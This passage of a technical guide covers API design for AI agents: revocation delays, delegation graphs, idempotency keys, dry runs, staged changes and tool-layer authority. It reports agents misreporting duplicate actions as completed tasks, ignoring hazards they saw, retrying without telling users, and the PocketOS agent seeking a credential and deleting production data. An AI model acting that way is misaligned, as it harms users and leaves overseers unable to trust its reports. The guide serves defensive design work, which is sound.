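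The propagation delay is the time between revocation and the moment every server rejects the credential. For an agent making 5 calls a second, a delay of 60 minutes allows 18,000 further calls, 5 minutes allows 1,500 and 30 seconds allows 150. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026), a proposal for revoking agents' authority, suggests budgeting for the calls that a service may still accept after a revocation. The budget is the call rate multiplied by the sum of the credential's lifetime and the delivery delay. If tokens last 5 minutes and a revocation notice takes 30 seconds to arrive, the budget at 5 calls a second is 1,650 calls.

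The other two parts of the exposure are often longer. Suppose Ana takes 20 minutes to notice that her agent is changing the wrong invoices and 10 minutes to find its key, and the propagation delay is 30 seconds. The agent can make 9,150 calls in that time. Cutting the delay to 5 seconds would prevent 125 of them, while an alert that reached Ana after one minute would prevent 5,700. A lower rate limit would also help, since halving the rate halves the calls at every stage.

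Revocation is useful against harm that builds up over many calls. At PocketOS, a single call did the damage, so revocation would have come too late unless someone had already noticed the agent searching for a credential.

### How long deleted Google keys keep working

Deleting an API key in a dashboard may not disable it immediately. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon measured the delay at Google Cloud for the security company Aikido. In each of ten trials over two days, the researchers created a key, deleted it and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes. The deleted keys kept working for between nearly 8 and nearly 23 minutes, with a median of about 16. Google told users in a dialog that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests".

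Google's servers stopped accepting a deleted key at different times. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. The researchers also ran five trials from virtual machines in three regions. Over the whole window, the median success rate was about 49% from the United States and Europe and 22% from Asia.

An account holder who tests a deleted key once may therefore wrongly conclude that it no longer works. If 5% of requests still succeed, a single request will probably be rejected, but an agent that keeps retrying at 5 calls a second will get through about once every 4 seconds. Leon recommends treating a deletion as a 30-minute operation and watching for successful requests from the key during that time. Rejected requests are less informative because Google's traffic graph groups those from all deleted keys under one label.

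Other Google credentials stopped working much sooner after deletion. A newer type of key for Gemini, Google's language model, took about one minute, and service account keys, which belong to programs, took about five seconds. Google can evidently cancel credentials quickly at its scale, but it closed Leon's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, Google considers the delay a known property of the system, not a security issue. The ten trials can't establish the longest possible delay, and a higher request rate might have revealed a longer one.

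Leon recounts an earlier finding by Eduard Agavriloae that AWS keys kept working for about four seconds after they were deleted, long enough for someone to use them to create new credentials.

### One credential for each agent

If two agents share a GitHub token, revoking it to stop one also stops the other. Dodds (2026), in *How to revoke AI agent access in one place*, points out that people then hesitate to revoke it, just when they need to act quickly. They may also have to track down one agent's keys in a configuration file, an environment file and a chat transcript, then revoke them on a separate settings page for each service. If each agent has its own credential for each service, people can stop one agent without interrupting the others, and the log shows which agent made each call.

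Dodds's article promotes Kody, a credential broker. Each agent connects to Kody under its own authorization, so an account holder can disconnect one agent from every service at once without replacing any keys. As with any broker, disconnecting an agent does not fully cut off its access if it can find a copy of a key elsewhere.

Credentials are often stored in more than one place. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, analysed data from 6,943 machines compromised in an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies of each. Replacing a key may therefore mean updating it in several places, and someone who only deletes the copies they remember will probably miss some.

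### Withdrawing one delegation

Revocation becomes harder when agents pass authority to other agents. Suppose Ana authorizes an invoice agent and a calendar agent. Both delegate to a lookup helper, which delegates to a translation agent. The invoice agent finishes its work and withdraws its delegation to the helper. The helper and the translation agent should still be able to work for the calendar agent.

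Liu and colleagues represent this as a graph in which each delegation is a link. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a trusted starting point, in this case Ana. If reach(G) is the set of agents that such paths reach in graph G, withdrawing the link e should cancel:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except", so T(e) contains every agent that had a path before the withdrawal and has none afterwards. In the example, T(e) is empty because the calendar agent still has a path.

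Two simpler rules give wrong results. One cancels every agent below the withdrawn link, so it would stop both the helper and the translation agent. The other cancels only agents within one organization. Suppose the calendar agent had never been involved, and another company ran the translation agent. Withdrawing the link should then cancel both agents, but the second rule would stop the helper and leave the translation agent running on authority that no longer exists.

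Withdrawals made at the same time have to be calculated together. Suppose the invoice agent and the calendar agent both withdraw from the helper. If each withdrawal is calculated separately, no agent is cancelled, because the other path seems to remain. The correct result is to cancel both the helper and the translation agent. In tests on random graphs, Liu and colleagues found that calculating withdrawals separately missed at least one agent that should have been cancelled in about 21% of the sets they sampled. This matters most in an emergency, when someone is likely to cancel several delegations at once.

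The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and 13 of them included an agent with more than one source of authority. In a replay of 1,960 single withdrawals, the rule that cancels everything below the link gave the correct result in 35.7% of cases, and the rule that stops at the organization's boundary did so in 49.0%. Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, so the rates in real systems may be very different, but the two kinds of error result from the shape of the graph and will occur wherever agents are shared or work across companies.

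VERA lets a service check the result of a revocation without asking a central authority. Whoever runs an agent signs the delegations it makes and withdraws, and a complete list of those it has accepted, so that nobody can hide a delegation path that still exists. The check took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. A service would run it once when it receives a revocation, not on every call. VERA doesn't deliver the revocation, so the propagation delay remains.

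The path rule works when a task ends, but not when an agent is compromised. If the helper is following an attacker's instructions, Ana needs to cancel all its permissions, including those it received from the calendar agent. A revocation API should therefore let her either apply the path rule or cancel everything. It must also apply the path rule to each permission separately. If only the invoice agent gave the helper permission to change invoices, the helper should lose that permission even though it can still read the calendar.

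When an agent exchanges its OAuth token for one that a helper can use, the token exchange standard doesn't link the two tokens' later validity by default. Revoking the first token therefore stops the second only if the authorization server tracks the connection between them. If it doesn't, a short lifetime for the helper's token limits the damage.

### Jobs already in the queue

An agent can schedule work that runs after its credential has been revoked. Suppose it asks a mail service at 14:00 to send a message at 18:00, and Ana revokes the agent's token at 15:00. If the mail service checks the token only when it accepts the job, the message still goes out.

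Zhou and Zhang describe related problems. A helper may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, a cached document may remain available after the agent has lost access to the source, and a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Checking the call that started the work can't prevent any of these.

A service should therefore record which credential and which delegation created each job, then check both again just before the job runs. Similarly, according to Dodds, Kody runs scheduled jobs as the person who turned them on and checks that person's current access. This stops a job when the person loses access, but the job may still run if the person only disconnects the agent that created it, because the person's own access remains. The revocation page could show these jobs and let the account holder decide which to cancel.

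Pausing an agent's scheduled jobs until a person has reviewed them is safer in most cases than cancelling them all automatically, provided that the service tells someone the jobs are waiting. Cancelling would be simpler, but it could stop a payment that is still owed or the second half of a data transfer.

### What revocation leaves behind

Revoking a credential can't retrieve data that an agent has copied or recall an email it has sent. It also may not end access that the agent created while the credential worked, such as another key or a new database password.

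AWS warns that someone with an exposed key may have used it to issue temporary credentials, which last between 15 minutes and 36 hours depending on how they were obtained. Deleting the key doesn't end these credentials, so the administrator has to invalidate them separately.

After revoking a key, the account holder should check the log for anything that gives access and was created or changed with that key. Services could make this much easier by recording which key created each credential and offering to cancel, in one step, all credentials created directly or indirectly with the revoked key.

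The account holder also has to fix whatever exposed the key. CISA's *Rotate Application Programming Interface (API) Keys* (2025), guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends finding out how an attacker got the key and removing any malware before issuing a new one. Otherwise the attacker can take the new one too. Similarly, an agent that prints its credentials in a log will probably print the replacement as well.

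### Signals between services

Often one service discovers a problem and another has to cancel the credential. For example, a company's login system may detect that someone has taken over Ana's account while the invoice service continues to accept tokens issued for her. When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote their standard, authorization servers had no standard way to notify an API that they had revoked a signed token.

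The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework now provides a common format for this kind of notice. One service subscribes to another's events and receives a signed message when, for example, the other service ends a user's session or a user's credential changes. The receiving service decides how to respond. An API that receives these notices can check each token against a short list of revoked ones, which keeps the speed of signed tokens and still lets the API reject a revoked token within seconds.

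The message should include the reason Ana's session ended, because the receiver's response depends on it. If someone stole her password, her agents should stop, but if she logged out for the evening, an agent she authorized to work overnight should perhaps continue. The agent's token should identify both Ana and the agent so that the service can find it. Messages can arrive late or get lost, so tokens still need to expire soon.

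### How Cloudflare cancels a leaked token

The most automated signals are those indicating that a credential has leaked. Cloudflare's tokens used to look like any random string, so scanning software had difficulty recognizing them. New ones begin with a prefix that identifies the type: "cfk_" for the older full-access key, "cfut_" for a user's scoped token and "cfat_" for an account-owned token. The prefix is followed by 40 characters and a checksum, a short code calculated from the rest of the token.

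Hutchings and colleagues describe what happens if a developer, or a developer's agent, publishes such a token in a public repository on GitHub:

1. GitHub scans the commit, the set of changes that the developer uploaded, and finds a string with a Cloudflare prefix.
2. It recalculates the checksum. A random string that happens to start with "cfut_" will almost certainly fail this test.
3. It notifies Cloudflare through a webhook, an automatic request from one service to another.
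4. Cloudflare revokes the token.
5. Cloudflare emails the user, who can create a new one.

The checksum shows only that the string has the right form, so Cloudflare has to check whether the token still works. For a private repository, GitHub notifies the user and lets them decide whether to revoke the token. Treating private repositories differently makes sense because anyone can read a public repository, while a token in a private one may be known only to colleagues. Revoking that token without warning could interrupt a working system.

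Nobody has to notice the leak or find the right settings page, so this process removes most of the first two parts of the exposure time. Hutchings and colleagues don't measure how long the steps take. Someone could still have used the token first, so the user should check the log. Tokens in the old format keep working, so the oldest ones are still the hardest to detect unless their owners replace them.

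### Leaked secrets that still work

Most leaked secrets are not cancelled this quickly. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid. Popular setup guides often recommend putting keys directly into these files.

Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The agent may not have caused the difference, since developers decide what to publish, and those who use agents may work on projects that need more keys.

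In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier the share had been nearly 70%, so owners had revoked very few in twelve months. The share was higher for newer leaks, at 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. For the secrets that still work, the propagation delay hardly matters, because nobody has started to revoke them.

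GitGuardian says teams avoid replacing secrets because they fear breaking production systems. The company has an interest in emphasizing the problem, but its explanation is plausible because a key used for years may be stored in places nobody remembers. A way to replace keys without interrupting service would remove much of this fear.

### Rotation with an overlap

If a rotation retires the old secret as soon as the new one exists, every program that hasn't received the new secret fails. An overlap period in which both secrets work prevents this.

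Paddle's *Rotate API keys* describes such a process. In its example, a program requests a rotation at 09:00 with a one-hour overlap. Paddle returns a new secret, which it shows only once, and marks the rotation as pending. At 09:05, a program uses the new secret for the first time. This activates it, changes the status to completed and starts the overlap, so the old secret stops working at 10:05. The key's name, identifier and permissions stay the same. The overlap can last up to 24 hours or be set to zero, in which case the old secret stops working as soon as a program uses the new one.

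The overlap starts when a program first uses the new secret, so a delay in distributing that secret doesn't cause an outage. But if no program ever uses it, the rotation stays pending and the old secret keeps working, so requesting a rotation isn't enough to revoke the old secret.

Paddle sends events that let other programs follow the process. It sends api_key_rotation.updated when a rotation is complete, and api_key.expiring and api_key.expired when the key itself is about to expire or has expired. The api_key.created and api_key.updated events also show whether a key can be rotated, which its owner has to choose when creating it. Owners of older keys have to create a new key once and replace the old one by hand. Paddle advises them to wait at least an hour and check when the old key was last used before revoking it, because that record can be up to an hour out of date.

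Paddle's *Rotate API keys automatically with AWS Secrets Manager* (2026) announced scheduled rotation from 6 July. Secrets Manager, Amazon's service for storing credentials, requests the new key, saves it and starts using it without a person copying anything. At each rotation, Paddle sets the key to expire one day after the next scheduled rotation. If the schedule stops, the key expires instead of working forever.

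CISA notes that rotating keys at least every 90 days is usually recommended. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft, but a program that makes 5 calls a second can make almost 39 million calls in 90 days. Leak detection and a narrow scope are therefore still necessary. Regular rotation also gives the account holder practice, so that replacing a key in an emergency is less likely to cause an outage.

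### When to revoke first

If a stolen key keeps working for 24 hours alongside its replacement, the thief can make 432,000 more calls at 5 a second. Paddle's guide therefore tells customers to revoke an exposed key first and then replace it. CISA lists the steps for a compromised key in the opposite order: generate a new key, replace the old one, then revoke it. CISA's order reduces the risk of downtime but leaves the thief with access until the replacement is finished.

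Revoking first is better when a stranger may have the key and could do serious harm with it, such as deleting data, making payments or copying customer records, because an outage usually ends once the new key is in place, but the owner can't recover stolen data. CISA's sequence is reasonable if the key can do little harm or the owner can switch to the new one within minutes. It also suits a system where an interruption would be dangerous, as long as someone monitors the old key's use in the meantime.

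People revoke keys more readily if they can undo a mistake. Paddle lets a customer reactivate a key within 60 minutes of revoking it by mistake, but not if it was revoked because it was exposed. Without that exception, a thief who had also gained access to the dashboard could restore the key.

### Should an agent rotate keys?

Lane (2026) writes in *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age* that people have usually rotated keys by logging into a dashboard, clicking "regenerate" and copying the new value. A person who has to do this for hundreds of keys will probably do it rarely and make mistakes. An API lets a program replace each key on schedule and respond to a leak at any hour.

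The same API can give an agent more power than its task requires. If the agent requests a new secret itself, the response puts that secret into the text its language model processes, and the secret may end up in a log. The agent can also cut off every other program that relies on the old secret by setting the overlap between the two secrets to zero and using the new one.

A Paddle key can rotate only itself and keeps the same permissions, so an agent can't use rotation to obtain a stronger key. But a rotatable key needs no permission to rotate itself, so anyone who holds it can rotate it, including a thief. The request can also set a new expiry date, so an owner who gives an agent a rotatable key that expires on Friday can't rely on that date. A key without the rotatable option is safer for an agent's temporary work.

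Rotating a key can cause an outage. Paddle warns customers not to rotate a key through the API if Secrets Manager already rotates it, because the copy in Secrets Manager will stop working when the overlap between the old and new keys ends. An agent trying to help by replacing an old key could therefore interrupt payments without exceeding its permissions.

An API for rotating keys provides most of its benefit even if agents aren't allowed to use it. A secrets manager or a short script can rotate keys on a fixed schedule, and a broker can hold the new secret so that the agent never sees it. An agent can still help by writing the script, watching for expiry events or reporting that a key has appeared in a log.

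Letting an agent revoke its own credential is much less risky, because it can only reduce what the agent may do. RFC 7009 already lets a client revoke tokens issued to it, and only those. An agent that notices it has printed its token should be able to revoke it at once, even at night. If no other program shares the credential, a mistaken revocation at worst stops the agent's own work.

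## Operations that can be previewed, repeated safely and undone

A narrow scope and fast revocation don't stop an agent from making a permitted call by mistake. If Ana lets an agent pay invoices, its token also lets it pay the wrong invoice, or the right one twice. An API can limit this harm through the design of its operations.

### A payment whose reply is lost

If an agent sends a €450 payment for invoice 1042 and the connection times out, the agent can't tell whether the request never arrived, the server made the payment but the reply was lost, or the server is still processing it. If the agent tries again, it may pay the invoice twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may get nothing.

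An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no effect beyond that of the first call. In HTTP, reading, replacing and deleting a resource are idempotent, but POST, the usual method for creating something such as a payment, is not. An idempotency key is a unique value that makes a POST request safe to repeat. Many payment companies already accept one, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard header for it, which is still a draft:

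```http
POST /payments HTTP/1.1
Host: pay.example
Idempotency-Key: "5b1c0a52-7f0e-4c39-9d5e-2f6f0c8e41aa"
Content-Type: application/json

{"invoice": 1042, "amount": "450.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

1. The agent's program creates a random value for this payment and saves it before sending the request.
2. The server has not seen the key before, so it records the key with a fingerprint of the body, such as a checksum, and makes the payment.
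3. It stores the outcome with the key.
4. If the same key and body arrive again, the server returns the stored outcome and doesn't pay again. If the first request is still running, it returns a 409 (conflict).
5. If the same key arrives with a different body, the server rejects the request with a 422, because the client has either reused a key by mistake or changed the payment.

The table shows how many payments the supplier receives.

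| First request | Retry without a key | Check the list, retry if the payment is absent | Retry with the same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never arrived | One | One | One |
| Paid, reply lost | Two | One | One |
| Still running | Two | Two, if the agent checks too early | One |

### How often agents pay twice

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, software deployment and similar work. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. When the first request was still running, the check found nothing and they repeated the action in 56% of episodes. In another test, the network delivered one request twice. The agent received no error to react to, and 74% of episodes ended with a duplicate action.

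In the original services, only two of the eleven operations that needed a key accepted one. When Li added key support to all eleven, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. Once the tool descriptions mentioned keys, the agents attached one in 98% of episodes. Waiting before checking worked much less well when nobody knew how long a request might take. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour acted exactly once in 84% of episodes and took 50 minutes on average, compared with 92% and about one minute for agents that used keys.

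The services were simulated and Li chose the delays, so real rates will differ. But real services have the same problem with requests that are still running, because checking can't reveal an effect that hasn't happened yet. Users are also unlikely to learn about duplicates from the agent, which reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained one.

### How idempotency keys fail

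A key protects a payment only if the retry uses the same key. In two of Li's episodes, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate. The program that runs the agent should therefore create one key for each intended payment and use it in place of any key the model supplies on a retry. Software that retries automatically without a key is worse. When Li added a layer that silently repeated failed calls, as many client libraries do, the share of episodes in which the agent acted exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

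Some systems calculate the key from the request so that nobody has to remember it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a block of time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected input fields and by default returns the first result for any repeated request within 24 hours. Both treat two intended payments as one if the supplier, amount and other chosen fields match. With time blocks, a retry just after a block ends also gets a new key. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the request after a timeout, but instead change the arguments, split the request or switch tools. If it splits the €450 payment into two of €225, neither matches the original key or its fingerprint.

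Idempotency keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its API may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of 30 minutes, so an agent that waits an hour for a person's advice and then retries can bill a customer twice. A service should publish how long its keys last, and if a key has expired, the agent's program should look up the payment before retrying.

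Stripe's older API stores errors too. If the first attempt returns a 500 (a general server error), every retry with that key returns the same 500. An agent may conclude that it needs a new key, but the payment may have gone through. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore tells developers not to use a new key until they know what happened to the first request.

### Dry runs

An idempotency key makes sure that the agent pays the wrong supplier only once. To catch the wrong supplier, someone has to see what a call would do before it happens. In a dry run, the server checks a request and reports its effects without carrying it out. A dry run of a deletion might return this:

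```json
{
  "would_delete": ["volume db-1", "14 backups of db-1"],
  "environment": "production",
  "reversible_until": null,
  "state_version": "a81f"
}
```

A preview helps catch mistaken beliefs about the target, such as the PocketOS agent's guess that its deletion would affect only staging. It requires an extra call, and the service's developers have to keep it consistent with the real operation. A preview that omits an effect is worse than none because it makes the call look safe.

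The data may also change between the preview and the call. The agent can send back the "state_version" value with the real request, and the server can refuse if anything relevant has changed since the preview. Even an accurate preview helps only if someone pays attention to it. In the replicated incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, agents often read output that showed the hazard and went ahead without mentioning it, so for a dangerous operation the program should show the preview to a person or compare it with a rule, such as "never in production".

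### Staged changes

Staging goes further by collecting the agent's changes and holding them until someone approves. In Railway's dashboard, as Abdelwahab describes it, a user can add a service, change a variable and remove a database, then review the result as a diff, a list of differences from the current state. The user can discard individual changes before deploying the rest. Judging the whole result at once is easier than judging each command separately.

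*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area, shows the agent what each command changed, and lets it return to an earlier state. Only the user can commit the changes to the real files. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agents noticed and reversed the harm. In the other 3, the changes looked right to the agent, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

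Staging delays changes until someone reviews them, which breaks scripts that rely on their changes taking effect immediately. Staging gives no protection if the agent is allowed to approve its own changes, so deploying them should require a permission the agent doesn't have. A service also can't stage effects outside itself. It can hold back an email, but it can't show how the recipient would react. If an agent has read a password, it still has the password after its changes are rejected, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files.

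### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, the server hides an item immediately but keeps the data for a fixed period, during which the account holder can restore it even if nobody reviewed the deletion beforehand. Scripts can keep calling the same operation. But the service has to store data that the customer no longer wants, which may conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data quickly.

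The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday under a 48-hour delay, the data is gone at 18:00 on Sunday, perhaps before anyone is back at work. The service should notify a person when a deletion begins and state in the response when it becomes permanent. Any operation that skips the delay needs its own permission, because otherwise an agent trying to free up space may call it.

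Recovery can also fail when backups are lost along with the original, as they were at PocketOS. Backups need their own deletion delay and preferably their own credential. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar problem with Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with the files.

Delayed deletion also fails to protect data that an agent overwrites. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In those that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack, writing to files was a more common problem (44%) than deleting them (39%). Of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss. A service that stores earlier versions of each record can undo both kinds of mistake.

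### Caps that several agents share

A cap on rate or spending limits the damage from a repeated mistake, but it does not help if the first permitted call does all the damage. If an agent may delete only ten invoices an hour, a faulty loop does little damage before someone notices, but a legitimate cleanup of 200 invoices takes 20 hours. The cap should apply to the number of invoices deleted rather than the number of requests, since one bulk request could otherwise delete them all.

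Zhou and Zhang show how separate caps can let total spending exceed the intended limit. Suppose Ana allows €500 for a task, and the agent passes the work to two helpers with a cap of €500 each. Both stay within their caps and together spend €1,000. The payment service should keep one balance for the task. Before a helper pays €450, the service reserves that amount, which leaves €50 for the other. It has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step, or both helpers could spend the same €500.

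If a payment times out and the service releases the reserved €450, another helper can spend it, although the first payment may have gone through. The service should keep the money reserved until it confirms the outcome, even if this delays the task.

### Confirming one exact request

An API can require a person's approval for irreversible actions. Many agents let users give this approval broadly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists session-wide permissions in GitHub's Copilot CLI and an "always allow" option in Claude Code. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks to replace one word in one file. One of the options also allows every later use of the same editing command, on any file.

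An approval given hours earlier is weaker because the user could not yet see what the agent would do. Suppose Ana agrees at 09:00 that the agent may pay this month's suppliers. At 15:00 an invoice arrives with a new bank account, possibly from a fraudster. Her approval seems to cover the payment, but she never saw the account number. If the API asks her to approve €450 to that account, she has a chance to notice the change.

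*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, accepts each approval only once and only for the exact call that was approved, as does the approval page that WorkOS recommends. *SkillGuard* (2026) lets an approval last for a whole session but keeps the original limits on resources, so the user sees fewer prompts without granting wider access.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate, a program that checks each of an agent's calls against rules derived from a company's written policy. In one test, a simulated airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking and get an explicit "yes". The gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't pass the check by claiming that the user agreed. If an approval works only once, the design also has to settle what happens when the approved call fails.

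In one conversation, the user confirmed a booking, but the agent's first call failed because of a data-format error. The agent retried without telling the user. The gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation, so the agent apologized and transferred the user to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this outcome, arguing that each attempt needs new consent because an agent that retries by itself can depart from what the user approved.

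Their rule is safe but strict, since the user lost the booking because of a formatting error. Asking for a second "yes" would have been better than handing over the conversation. An API could avoid most such cases by validating the request in a dry run before the user sees it. It could also tie the approval to the request's fingerprint and idempotency key. An identical retry could then go ahead, because it can't create a second booking, while a changed request would need new approval.

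With the gate, the share of the agent's changes that broke the airline's rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. If a single "yes" may cover a list of several changes, the original share was only 36.8%. An approval page should therefore state whether a "yes" covers one change or the whole list.

### Keeping friction for what nobody can undo

Developers object that delays and prompts break automation. They also object that frequent prompts teach people to approve without reading, and the evidence for this is strong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which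 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that the participants wrote in advance blocked even fewer of them, so replacing prompts with users' own rules is not an easy solution.

A better answer is to prompt rarely. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The system blocks some outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. Ana's invoice service might divide its operations like this:

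| Operation | Can Ana undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft invoice | Yes, from stored versions | No prompt |
| Delete an invoice | Yes, for 48 hours | Delay and a notice to Ana |
| Pay a known supplier a small amount | Perhaps, if the supplier returns it | Idempotency key and a shared cap |
| Pay a new account | Often not | Approval of the exact payment |
| Email every customer | No | Preview of the recipients, then approval |

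The service has to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones itself, because agents don't reliably do so. In Li's tests, after an unclear failure, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and reversible ones in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give no sign that agents take more care when they can't undo an action. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that prompts state whether the user can reverse the action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired.

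Scripts can't answer approval prompts, so requiring approval for even a few operations will break some automation. A service can offer a separate permission to skip approval, for scripts whose steps someone has reviewed. An agent that finds such a script's credential could also skip approval, so the credential should cover only the operations and resources that the script uses.

Reversible operations can also cause serious harm. With a 48-hour delay, PocketOS could have restored its database, but the bookings would still have been unavailable until someone restored it. For a system in constant use, the service should both ask for approval before the deletion and keep the data afterwards.

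## Tool layers that hold more authority than their caller

An API allows or refuses a request based on the credential it receives. If Ana's agent calls the invoice service directly, the service receives the agent's token and can refuse anything Ana didn't allow. But if the agent calls it through a tool layer, the service receives the layer's credential, which may permit much more.

### Two hops and a test

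A call through a tool layer makes two hops, from the agent to the layer and from the layer to the API, usually with a different credential on each. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, an MCP server for Notion, a service for notes and documents. The server checks the token of the program that connects to it. It also obtains a Notion token and uses it to call Notion's API for the user.

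A tool layer is sound if it lets each caller do only what the API would allow that caller to do directly. Formally, L(c) ⊆ A(c) for every caller c, where L(c) is the set of operations that c can perform through the layer and A(c) is the set that the API would allow c directly. A caller here is a user and an agent together, with the limits that the user set, so Ana's read-only agent is a different caller from Ana.

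Suppose the layer calls the invoice service with an account that can read, change and delete every invoice, and offers all three operations to anyone in the company who signs in. For Ana's read-only agent, A(c) contains only reading, but L(c) contains all three. The layer fails the test even though it correctly authenticated Ana and the service correctly authenticated the layer.

A layer can offer fewer operations than the API and still be sound. It can also accept anonymous callers if the API would, as with a search of public documentation. But a sound layer isn't necessarily safe. If Ana gives her agent a full-access token, a sound layer may let the agent delete everything it could delete by calling the API directly with that token.

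### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this failure. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare had given one of its compilers permission to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file.

Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler had the right to write in that file's directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records. The operating system would have refused the same request made with the user's own authority.

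A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. In Hardy's example, a compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the user, and no way to specify which one it meant to use for each file. Hardy explains that checking file names in the compiler would not have solved this, because the compiler's directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

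Hardy's preferred solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it. The compiler could still have used its own capability to write its statistics. A tool layer can likewise use its own authority for its own records, such as a log, as long as callers can't choose what it writes to.

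In a tool layer, the agent names an invoice in an argument and the layer's credential authorizes the access. A list of forbidden invoices in the layer would have the same weakness as a list of forbidden file names. If the layer uses a token that represents Ana, the invoice number alone gives no access, because the service checks it against her permissions.

The same problem can arise with data that the layer stores. Some MCP servers give the agent an identifier for something they keep between calls, such as a shopping cart. Unlike a capability, this identifier is only text that someone else might copy or guess. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore says that servers should not treat possession of it as authentication, and recommends storing each item under the verified user's identity.

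Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as another version of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text causes an agent to misuse the user's authority. Giving each user a separate token doesn't prevent this, because the agent uses authority that the user has.

### A shared credential

The simplest design gives the layer one broad credential for all its callers. The API can't tell them apart, so the layer has to make every check the API would have made for each caller and keep those checks up to date. If Ana loses access to an invoice folder at noon and the layer copies roles every night, her agent can still read that folder all afternoon.

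But some callers have no user to represent. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) notes that one server may have to serve both a person, whose calls should run as that person, and an automation, which needs a service account. Cloudflare's *Service token support for MCP server portals* (2026) describes a product for automations. An agent uses a service token instead of a browser login to connect to a portal, a shared entry point to several MCP servers. The administrator turns off per-user login for each linked server, and the portal uses an admin credential for that server instead.

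The administrator also has to allow the service token at the portal and at every linked server, so strangers can't use the portal. But agents admitted to the same server share a credential there. That credential should permit only actions that every one of them is allowed to take, or each agent should have its own credential.

### Forwarding the caller's token

The layer could instead forward the agent's token to the API unchanged, so that the API applies Ana's permissions. This seems to satisfy the soundness test, but the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) forbid it. A server must accept only tokens issued for itself and must not pass on any others.

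The rule follows from the token's audience, the service that should accept it. If the invoice service is the audience, the layer should have rejected the token. If the layer is the audience, the invoice service should reject it. Forwarding works only when at least one of them skips the check, and each omission has consequences:

- If the layer skips it, a token that someone stole from another of Ana's applications may also work at the layer.
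- An agent whose token works at the API can call the API directly, which bypasses any rate limit or monitoring in the layer.
- The API's log may attribute the calls to the program that first received the token, with no sign of the layer that sent them.
- If several services accept the same token, someone who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

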